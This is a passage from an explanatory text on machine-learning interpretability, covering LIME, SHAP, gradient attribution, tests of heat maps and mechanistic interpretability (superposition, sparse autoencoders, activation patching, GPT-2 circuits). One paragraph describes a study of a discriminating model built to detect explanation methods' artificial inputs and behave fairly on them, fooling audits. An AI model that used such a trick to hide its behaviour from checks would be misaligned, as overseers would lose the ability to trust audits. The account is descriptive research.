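| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers planted this flaw, though people sometimes retell it as one that LIME discovered. The experiment had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and no reliable classifier for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the students became better at judging classifiers or just more suspicious. The rise from 12 to 25 is harder to dismiss, since the explanations pointed at the snow. Snow is also an easy case, because it occupies its own patches of the image and everyone knows it is not part of a wolf.

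### Different samples and different neighbourhoods

LIME chooses its variants at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. An image cut into 30 patches has about a billion variants, and LIME might query the model on 5,000 of them. If two patches matter about equally and only one can be among the top K, which one the user sees may depend on chance. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives more weight to samples near the input, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

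More samples reduce this noise but take longer to compute. LIME took under three seconds to explain a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier of the time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey that shares its title with the 2019 one, adds that small surrogates are difficult to train to mimic today's largest models, and that bigger surrogates are harder to read.

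However many samples we take, we still have to choose how wide the neighbourhood should be. In the "not good" example, we queried every possible variant, so there was no sampling noise. Yet if we reduce σ from 2 to 0.5, a variant with one word missing gets a weight of only 0.02 and the empty text almost none. The coefficient of "good" then changes from +0.12 to −0.09, so the word now counts as evidence against a positive review. Both figures describe something true about the model. The negative one reflects the effect of deleting "good" from this review, which raises the score from 0.2 to 0.3, while the positive one also gives weight to the effect of "good" when "not" is absent. A user who sees only a bar chart can't tell which of these the coefficient represents.

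*s-LIME* (2022) examines this problem and finds that the width affects the meaning of the scores as well as their fidelity. In *bLIMEy* (2019), Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that LIME is one of a family of local surrogates, and they split the method into modules that an engineer can replace independently. Changing the width or any of these modules can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

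In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat a LIME explanation as a statistic, a short summary of a complicated function, much as an average summarizes a dataset. A useful statistic answers a clear question. Attribution methods are all supposed to show which inputs were important, yet they often give very different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues prefer methods that answer a definite question, such as a counterfactual explanation, which finds what would have to change for the output to be different.

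### Rudin's argument against substitutes

Rudin objects to the whole approach, arguing that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". A surrogate that was completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal the original, so we could use the surrogate instead. Any other surrogate misrepresents the model for some inputs, and one that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. She concludes that if we cannot know whether an explanation is correct, we cannot trust it or the model behind it.

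Her doubts about faithfulness have formal support. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) cites proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. When a readable surrogate does match a model, her advice to use the surrogate seems sound, especially for data like the recidivism records, where short rule lists do as well as COMPAS.

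The argument is weaker against local surrogates. A weighted sum that imitates an image classifier well around one photograph is useless for the next, so it cannot replace the classifier, but it may still be accurate where it applies. Anyone who can run both models can also catch some of the surrogate's errors by checking whether the two agree on a particular applicant, and can discard the explanation if they don't. This check cannot detect a surrogate that gives the same answer for a different reason, which seems to me the more serious half of Rudin's complaint.

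Cynthia Rudin prefers to call approximations of an opaque model's predictions "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Bordt and colleagues take a similar view, though they still use the word "explanation".

### Idealization as a reply

Several philosophers answer that science doesn't hold its own models to Rudin's standard. Physicists describe gases as if molecules had no size and did not attract one another, and they understand gases better for it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth and that deliberate distortions are common in it. Fleisher, in *Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022), defends LIME in particular. He argues that it leaves out inputs that hardly matter and highlights the causal patterns that do, which helps people without technical training. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, concedes that surrogates are always false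 and would replace the word "explainable" with "understandable". He thinks a surrogate needs only to be "true enough" of its target, and he judges understanding by how successfully a person can use the system.

This reply shows that an inexact surrogate need not be worthless, but it doesn't show that any given surrogate is a good idealization. Sullivan herself wants a way to separate idealizations from deceptive explanations. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, but LIME's users are seldom told where its weighted sum stops working, and a dishonest developer can exploit that. The race rule is a bad idealization because it adds a variable the model never used, instead of leaving out some that matter little. Páez's test of successful use might not catch this, since a rule with the wrong variable may still help people predict what the model will do.

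The reply is weaker still when scientists use a surrogate to learn about the world. Oh's 2024 paper defended post-hoc methods as a way to advance understanding of natural phenomena, provided that scientists validate the results empirically. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set out how little the explanation contributes without that validation. Scientists check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not justify a claim about causes.

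Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses if outside theory or evidence gives a reason to take them seriously, but that only further evidence can confirm them. For instance, the asthma rule from the pneumonia records described a real pattern but not its cause.

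## Dividing a prediction among its inputs with SHAP

LIME's coefficient for "good" in the review "not good" changed sign when we narrowed the neighbourhood, and LIME gives no rule for choosing its width. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to avoid such arbitrary choices. They listed properties, or axioms, that a division of a prediction among its inputs should satisfy, and argued that only one division satisfies them all. The case for their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), therefore rests on these axioms instead of on how closely a fitted model matches the original.

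### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the formula behind SHAP in 1953, for games in which players cooperate and then share what they have won. SHAP treats the input variables as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output with every input present and its output with none.

To find one input's share, put the inputs in a random order and add them one at a time. Record how much the output changes when this input arrives, then average that change over all possible orders. In symbols, the attribution of input i is

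φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The classifier in the "not good" example scored the empty text 0.5, "not" 0.3, "good" 0.9 and the whole review 0.2. "Not" lowers the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, −0.45. "Good" raises the score by 0.4 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.1 if it comes second, so its attribution is +0.15. Adding both attributions to the starting 0.5 gives exactly 0.20, the score for the whole review, whereas LIME's weighted sum gave 0.30.

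Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if its distance weights are replaced with a particular formula. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and the empty input, which forces the sum to be exact at both. They called this version Kernel SHAP. An exact calculation requires v(S) for every set of inputs, so in practice Kernel SHAP uses a sample of these sets, as LIME does.

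### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Lundberg and Lee required three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an input absent from the case gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if an input contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other inputs are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second. Their theorem is that among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per input, only Shapley values have all three properties.

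The theorem needs a fourth property, symmetry, which means equal credit for inputs that contribute equally. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that consistency already implies symmetry, but Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), gives a counterexample. Suppose a model returns 3 if two inputs are both present, 1 if either is present alone, and 0 if neither is. A method that always removes the inputs in a fixed order credits the first with 3 − 1 = 2 and the second with 1 − 0 = 1. This method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, yet it treats two interchangeable inputs differently. Adding symmetry gives the Shapley answer of 1.5 each. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still repeats the version with three properties, although older characterizations of the Shapley value, such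 as the one in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), include a symmetry condition called anonymity.

Even the repaired theorem only determines how to divide the credit once we know v(S) for every set. It doesn't show that one number per input is enough to describe a model. For example, a second classifier might score the empty text 0.5, "not" 0.05, "good" 0.65 and "not good" 0.2. Here "good" adds 0.15 with or without "not", whereas in the first classifier "not" reverses the effect of "good". Yet SHAP assigns the same attributions in both cases, −0.45 to "not" and +0.15 to "good".

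Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the same way SHAP does. In one story, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom raises the score by 5 if added first and lowers it by 3 if added second, so SHAP gives each the average, (5 − 3)/2 = 1. They compared SHAP and other methods with the most common answer from 30 online participants, and did the same with 52 participants for a second story about sharing a prize. SHAP agreed with people much more closely than the other methods did. The participants knew the whole rule, so they were judging more than plausibility, but the evidence comes from two tiny models.

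### Filling in absent inputs

We can delete a word from a review, but a credit model cannot run without an income, so an engineer who wants to leave income out has to choose what to put in its place. Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", which means it assumes the engineer has already made that choice.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much depends on this with a model of two inputs that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. We want to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1). One option is to draw the missing input from its overall distribution, independently of the input we know. The other is to condition on the known input, drawing the missing one only from cases that share the known value.

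| Inputs present | Average output, filling in independently | Average output, conditioning on the data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

When we fill in the missing input independently, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0. When we condition on the data, whichever input comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25, although the model never uses x₂.

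Independent filling measures how the model's output changes, on average, when we set an input to a given value and leave the others alone. Conditioning measures how much we learn about the output from learning an input's value. Here, once we know x₂, we also know x₁ and therefore the output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the inputs as independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation should have been the definition. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, and that setting one input doesn't change the others, even if the things they represent affect each other in the outside world. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

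Conditioning can also give credit to inputs that the model ignores. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a weighted sum on records of 442 diabetes patients, and only three of the ten inputs received non-zero weights. Conditioning on the training data assigned credit to the other seven as well. If every value in a patient's record is unique, any single value identifies that patient, so whichever input comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives all ten inputs the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating similar values as equal helps, but somebody has to decide how similar they must be.

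Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each choice is useful for some purposes. They trained a model to predict loan defaults by a bank's customers, then reset each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their average values, one after another, up to ten. Resetting the inputs ranked highest by independent filling lowered the predicted risk far more than resetting those ranked highest by conditioning. This result was close to guaranteed, because their model was a weighted sum on the scale they measured (the logarithm of the odds). For a weighted sum, an input's attribution under independent filling is its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the prediction changes when that input is reset.

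In their second test, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The first training method favoured sparse models, which tend to pick one gene from a correlated group, so the model could miss genes that mattered. Conditioning spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40. But a training method that spreads weights over correlated genes did about as well with independent filling, and this took seconds, while estimating the conditional averages took six hours.

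Conditioning would also give race some credit in Rudin's imagined arrest model, even though that model uses only age and criminal history. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to detect a model that depends on a forbidden variable through stand-ins, but they note that simpler correlation checks can do the same.

Filling in inputs independently can produce unrealistic cases, as TREPAN's invented queries could. In the two-input example, it runs the model on (1, 0), which never occurs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) counts this as a serious problem, as well as conditioning's need for an extra model of how the inputs are related. Slack and colleagues (2020) used the unrealistic cases to attack LIME and SHAP. They built a model that discriminates against real people but detects the artificial variants these methods generate and makes unbiased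 predictions on them, so the explanations can make it look harmless.

### Gradients as attributions

Neural networks allow a kind of attribution that takes less computation. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient saliency calculates this rate for every pixel of an image and displays the sizes as a heat map.

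*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that a gradient measures sensitivity. There is therefore no reason to expect gradients to add up to the output. Suppose a loan score rises by 0.1 for every $10,000 of income up to $50,000 and then stays flat. For an applicant who earns $80,000, the gradient for income is zero, though the score is 0.5 higher than it would be with no income.

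Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, recovers that 0.5. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image or an income of zero, to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here f is the network and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The results add up to f(x) − f(x′). This method also has a uniqueness theorem, which shows that it is the only one that follows a single path from the baseline and always treats interchangeable inputs alike. It can still disagree with Shapley values. For the function x₁² · x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither input has any effect until the other is present. Both methods divide the total of 1 exactly, and both can be unique because their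 theorems cover different sets of methods.

Methods often disagree on trained models as well, and Bordt and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues (2024) among the evidence. Choosing a method then requires a test, and several popular tests are unreliable.

### Testing heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. If a method still produces much the same map, the map cannot be showing what the network learned. A method that only traces the edges of objects could fail this test and still produce maps that look sensible.

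Wang and Wang altered images imperceptibly until an untrained VGG-16 network classified 99.96% of them correctly, compared with 72.23% for the trained network on the original images. Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to draw coarse heat maps, neatly highlighted the objects for the trained network but not for the untrained one. The untrained network's maps may accurately show that it was not using the objects, though a viewer might mistake them for a failure of Grad-CAM.

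They found the same confusion in a common test called the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. They changed a readable model of handwritten digits so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to the score of every digit. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%, and the attributions were an exact account of the model both before and after the change. But the Pointing Game result fell from 100% to 0%, because the faithful explanation now gave the highest score to an implausible pixel.

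Another test, Pixel Flipping, masks pixels in order of their attribution and measures how quickly the model's performance drops. On VGG-16, masking pixels in random order lowered performance more than following Grad-CAM's ranking. Scattered holes may spoil an image more than one large hole does, in which case the test partly measures how well the model performs on unfamiliar images. Wang and Wang do not conclude that random scores explain the network better.

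### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can safely infer from an attribution. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, but a positive attribution for income does not necessarily mean that it would.

When a model has only one input, local accuracy requires that input's attribution to equal the output minus the average output. Suppose two models with income as their only input both give our applicant a score of 0.8, and both have an average output of 0.5. In the first model the score is still rising at this income, while in the second it has passed its peak and is falling. To raise the score, the applicant would need a higher income under the first model and a lower one under the second, yet income's attribution is +0.3 in both cases. Similarly,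 the attribution is zero whenever the output equals the average, however steeply the score is changing.

The theorem generalizes this to any number of inputs. It covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, provided the method also scores each input by its own function when the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. A sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, contains a model for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the input. A user who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of inferring that behaviour better than by guessing at random.

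A guarantee has to cover the worst case, which might not arise in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on eight standard datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 examples. To measure an input's actual effect, they made 20 copies of the example, shifted that input up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and recorded the outputs. They then tested how well attributions predicted whether raising the input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was near chance on images.

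Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe. They recommend that a user with a specific question change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. This method could hardly fail in their experiments, because they used the same procedure to establish the correct answers, but its advantage is that it directly tests what the model would do.

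Their result requires a flexible model, and for a weighted sum most attribution methods give the right answer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which attributions fail even for very simple functions if a single group of inputs is correlated. The paper proposes giving one score to a whole group of inputs.

### An irrelevant input with the highest score

Huang and Marques-Silva, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), compare SHAP with a logical standard like the one for shortening a decision tree's path. An input is relevant to an output if it belongs to some smallest possible set of inputs whose values guarantee that output. They prove that for any number of yes-or-no inputs from four up, there are functions where an irrelevant input gets the largest absolute Shapley value.

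A small example uses one of their building blocks. A model with switches A, B, C and D outputs 1 if D is on and exactly one of the other three is off. All four are on, so the output is 0. Fixing A, B and C on guarantees this output whether D is on or off, and if any of those three is not fixed, the output could be 1, so D is irrelevant. But if we set absent switches on or off with equal probability, D gets an attribution of about +0.17, and A, B and C get about −0.12 each.

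D scores highest because the Shapley value also counts orders in which D is revealed before the others. While A, B and C are unknown, learning that D is on doubles the chance that the output is 1. That is true of the model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which switches produced the 0. The proof shows that such functions exist, but not how often trained models resemble them.

### Attributions as summary statistics

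Bordt and colleagues, who treat explanations as statistics of functions, argue that most of these failures come from using a statistic to answer a question it was not designed for. An attribution can be correct without showing what happens when one input changes, just as an average can be correct without showing the spread of the data. They compare attributions with p-values, which scientists have misread for decades even though statisticians have defined them exactly.

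They also describe a respectable way to give a statistic meaning, which is to list the properties an informal idea must have and prove that only one formula has them. SHAP's theorem has this form. Its weakness is that local accuracy, consistency and symmetry constrain how we divide the credit, but the applicant asked about something else. A usable report would have to state what the number measures, for example, "with missing values drawn from last year's applicants, adding this applicant's debts lowered the score by 0.2, averaged over all orders". Few people would ask for that number, but they could at least tell that it doesn't predict the effect of paying off a debt.

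The statement must also specify which output it concerns. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that the most important input, and even the sign of an attribution, can depend on whether we explain a model's probability, its log-odds or its final yes-or-no decision.

Oh defends post-hoc methods in science generally, but takes the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues as support for methods designed for a particular task, which is a concession about SHAP as an all-purpose tool.

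Researchers still disagree about how to fill in absent inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common choices: drawing them at random, conditioning on the known inputs, and following the causal structure of the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the question "a source of controversy" and places several authors on the opposite side from where Chen and colleagues had placed them.

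Chen and colleagues had recommended conditioning for scientists who want to learn about the outcome itself. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a problem with this advice. In its main example, the inputs include a person's carbohydrate intake and blood glucose. Conditioning on glucose gives carbohydrate intake a misleading negative score, because it creates a correlation between intake and the outcome that does not reflect any effect of eating carbohydrates. The paper proposes calculating what would happen if someone intervened to set the other inputs. This requires knowledge of what causes what, which neither the model nor the axioms can supply.

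## Reverse engineering the computation inside a network

SHAP and integrated gradients depend only on how a model's output varies with its input, so they cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs by different arithmetic. The study of that arithmetic is called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

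An explanation of this kind must say what specific parts of the network compute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats it as a description of an algorithm with intermediate steps. The explanation is faithful to the extent that the values it predicts for those steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. Rudin's race rule would fail this test however well it matched the arrest model's outputs. The paper also requires an explanation to make claims that an experiment could refute.

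Researchers who reverse engineer networks admit that the whole project rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize to new inputs. Nobody has shown this for a whole language model. The evidence consists of individual tasks for which researchers have worked out the network's algorithm.

### Three claims from 2020

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the programme in three claims, which they called speculative:

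- **Features:** the basic units of a network are internal features, each of which corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.
- **Circuits:** weights connect these internal features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
- **Universality:** similar internal features and circuits form in different networks.

Their best example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves in one orientation. When Olah and colleagues generated images to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible, they got curves, and the photographs that activated it most also contained curves in the expected orientation. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started responding.

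They then examined the weights. A curve neuron has positive weights from simpler curve neurons in the previous layer, arranged along the shape of the curve, so it adds up evidence for short pieces of that curve. Pieces in the opposite orientation get negative weights. Olah and colleagues understood this well enough to set all the weights by hand and build a detector that behaved much like the original. This was a demanding test of their explanation, but they could not rule out rare inputs that activate the neurons for some other reason, and they did not know what many of the smaller weights do.

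The evidence for universality was weaker, and "Zoom In" called it anecdotal. The researchers had seen curve neurons in several image classifiers but had not compared whole circuits systematically. If universality is false, researchers will have to start again with every new network.

### Superposition

Many neurons have more than one meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can read it as one step of an algorithm.

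Olah and colleagues traced one source of the mixing in InceptionV1, which has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish the two.

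A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a network has two activations in which to store three internal features. It can give each one a direction, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later unit reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the products. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Replacing negative readings with zero gives the correct result. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each, so the scheme works well only when features seldom occur together. Studying the first activation alone would be confusing because all three features change it.

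A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If internal features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active parts. It first calculates a strength for each candidate feature,

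fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where x is the list of activations and wᵢ and bᵢ are learned. It then rebuilds x as x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ plus a constant, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. In the example with three directions, a good autoencoder would represent the activations (1, 0) as A at strength 1 and the other two directions at strength 0.

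This formula doesn't refer to meaning, so a person, or a language model in their place, looks at the texts that activate a feature most and proposes a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and reports that by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters. It lists failures including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when someone repeats the training with a different random seed. The last failure is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the autoencoder has discovered the network's own units, since two equally good runs can produce different ones.

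An autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the layer computes it. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of activations called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these activations. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers, which consist of ordinary units like those in the loan example, process each token separately. At the end, the model converts the last token's activations into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and turns these scores into probabilities.

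A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again with only a few active features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where a feature for Jordan and a feature for sport together activate a feature for a discussion of basketball. Researchers can read such a step from the transcoder's weights. But a transcoder is a surrogate for part of the network, so Rudin's objection to surrogates also applies to it.

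### Ablation and activation patching

Finding a feature or a head that is active during a task does not prove that the network uses it. To test this, researchers change the part and watch the output. Consider these two prompts for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019:

1. When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
2. When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to

The first prompt should continue with "Mary". The second has the same grammar but no obvious answer, because no name is repeated. A convenient measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3.56 means the model assigns "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", since e³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35.

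Ablation removes part of the network. The crudest version sets an attention head's output to zero, but later layers may depend on the head's usual output, so this can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many sentences like the second prompt. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name, but removes the information about which name it is.

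Activation patching copies a value from one run of the model into another. We run the model on both prompts, then run it again on the first prompt with one head's output taken from the second. If the preference for "Mary" falls sharply, the head carried information that the answer depends on. The head may have influenced the output indirectly, through other heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, a refinement that changes the head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct one to the logits.

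### Addition on a circle

The most complete account is of a tiny model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. In modular addition, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 = 2.

The network learned to treat numbers as rotations. On a clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which ends at the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 on the clock, because a full turn returns to the start.

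A network has no dial, so it represents each turn by its cosine and sine. The calculation has four steps:

1. For an input a, look up cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and do the same for b. Here ω = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets how many turns the full range of numbers makes.
2. Use the attention and MLP layers to combine them into the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb),
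   sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. For every possible answer c, use the output weights to calculate
   cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc).
4. Repeat this for several values of k and add the results.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With only k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores almost as high, at 0.998. Adding k = 35 separates the two much more clearly, because the correct answer now scores 2 and an answer that is wrong by one scores only 0.63. But an answer that is wrong by three still scores 1.89, so a network needs several frequencies to give a clear result. Networks of this kind used between three and eight, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

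Nanda and colleagues checked the account by examining the weights and activations, and by ablating individual frequencies instead of individual neurons. They also used it to study "grokking", in which these networks first memorize the training sums and fail on all others, then much later become accurate on new sums, apparently all at once. They found that the trigonometric circuit had grown gradually before this jump, and that accuracy rose when training removed what the network had memorized.

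A computer did the routine part of this discovery, using a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to pick out the frequencies with the largest values. People had to think of looking for waves, recognize a trigonometric identity taught in school, and describe the whole computation as rotation. The task made this unusually easy because mathematicians already knew several ways to add on a circle. They have no comparable methods for most things a language model does.

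Modular addition has also become a test of universality. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism, and that simple networks without attention use every available frequency while transformers use far fewer. It argues that a more abstract algorithm covers these cases. Whether two networks have "the same" circuit therefore depends on how detailed the description is. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves combined through the same identities in a model that takes pictures of numbers and generates a picture of their sum. This supports universality across quite different architectures, but only for a task whose structure strongly favours one solution.

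### Mary and John in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a behavior that an ordinary language model had learned from ordinary text, and they chose sentences like the one about Mary and John. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two.

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, remove any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry out most of this procedure. That is a large share of the model's 144 heads, but each matters only at particular tokens, so the circuit contains just 1.1% of the model's combinations of head and token position.

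A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight and copies information from it. In the order in which they act, the main classes are:

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
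| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to "went", using the record left there, and also signal that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |

The "S" stands for the subject of the sentence, John. Two further classes of head also affect the output. Negative name mover heads attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads take over when researchers ablate the regular ones. Ablating all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so a researcher who relied on that test alone would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

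The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output. They first applied path patching to every head to find which ones directly affected the logits. Three heads strongly pushed the output towards the correct name and two pushed it away. They then looked for earlier heads that affected where those three attended, found the four S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards.

Researchers used path patching to rank the heads, then looked at what the heads attend to and named them. Some of the names have solid evidence. To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues fed individual names through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads, one carrying the repeated name and one carrying its position. The position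 had the larger effect, which would be hard to guess from a verbal description of the procedure.

Other names are more tentative. For the duplicate token heads, the researchers checked only that the heads attend to repeated tokens in random text, and they say they left out further tests for lack of time. Induction heads got their name in earlier work, where they continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that came next last time. In this task, their output serves as a pointer to a position. A component can evidently have different functions in different tasks, so a label from one task may be misleading in another.

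The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers. Ablating any one of them except the first left the model able to do the task, but ablating all the later ones together made it fail, so the later layers must contribute something the circuit doesn't describe. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and it did not pass the hardest tests.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

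Tracing heads by hand took a research team a lot of work for just one kind of sentence. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic automated much of the process. Ameisen and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others as the model produced one output.

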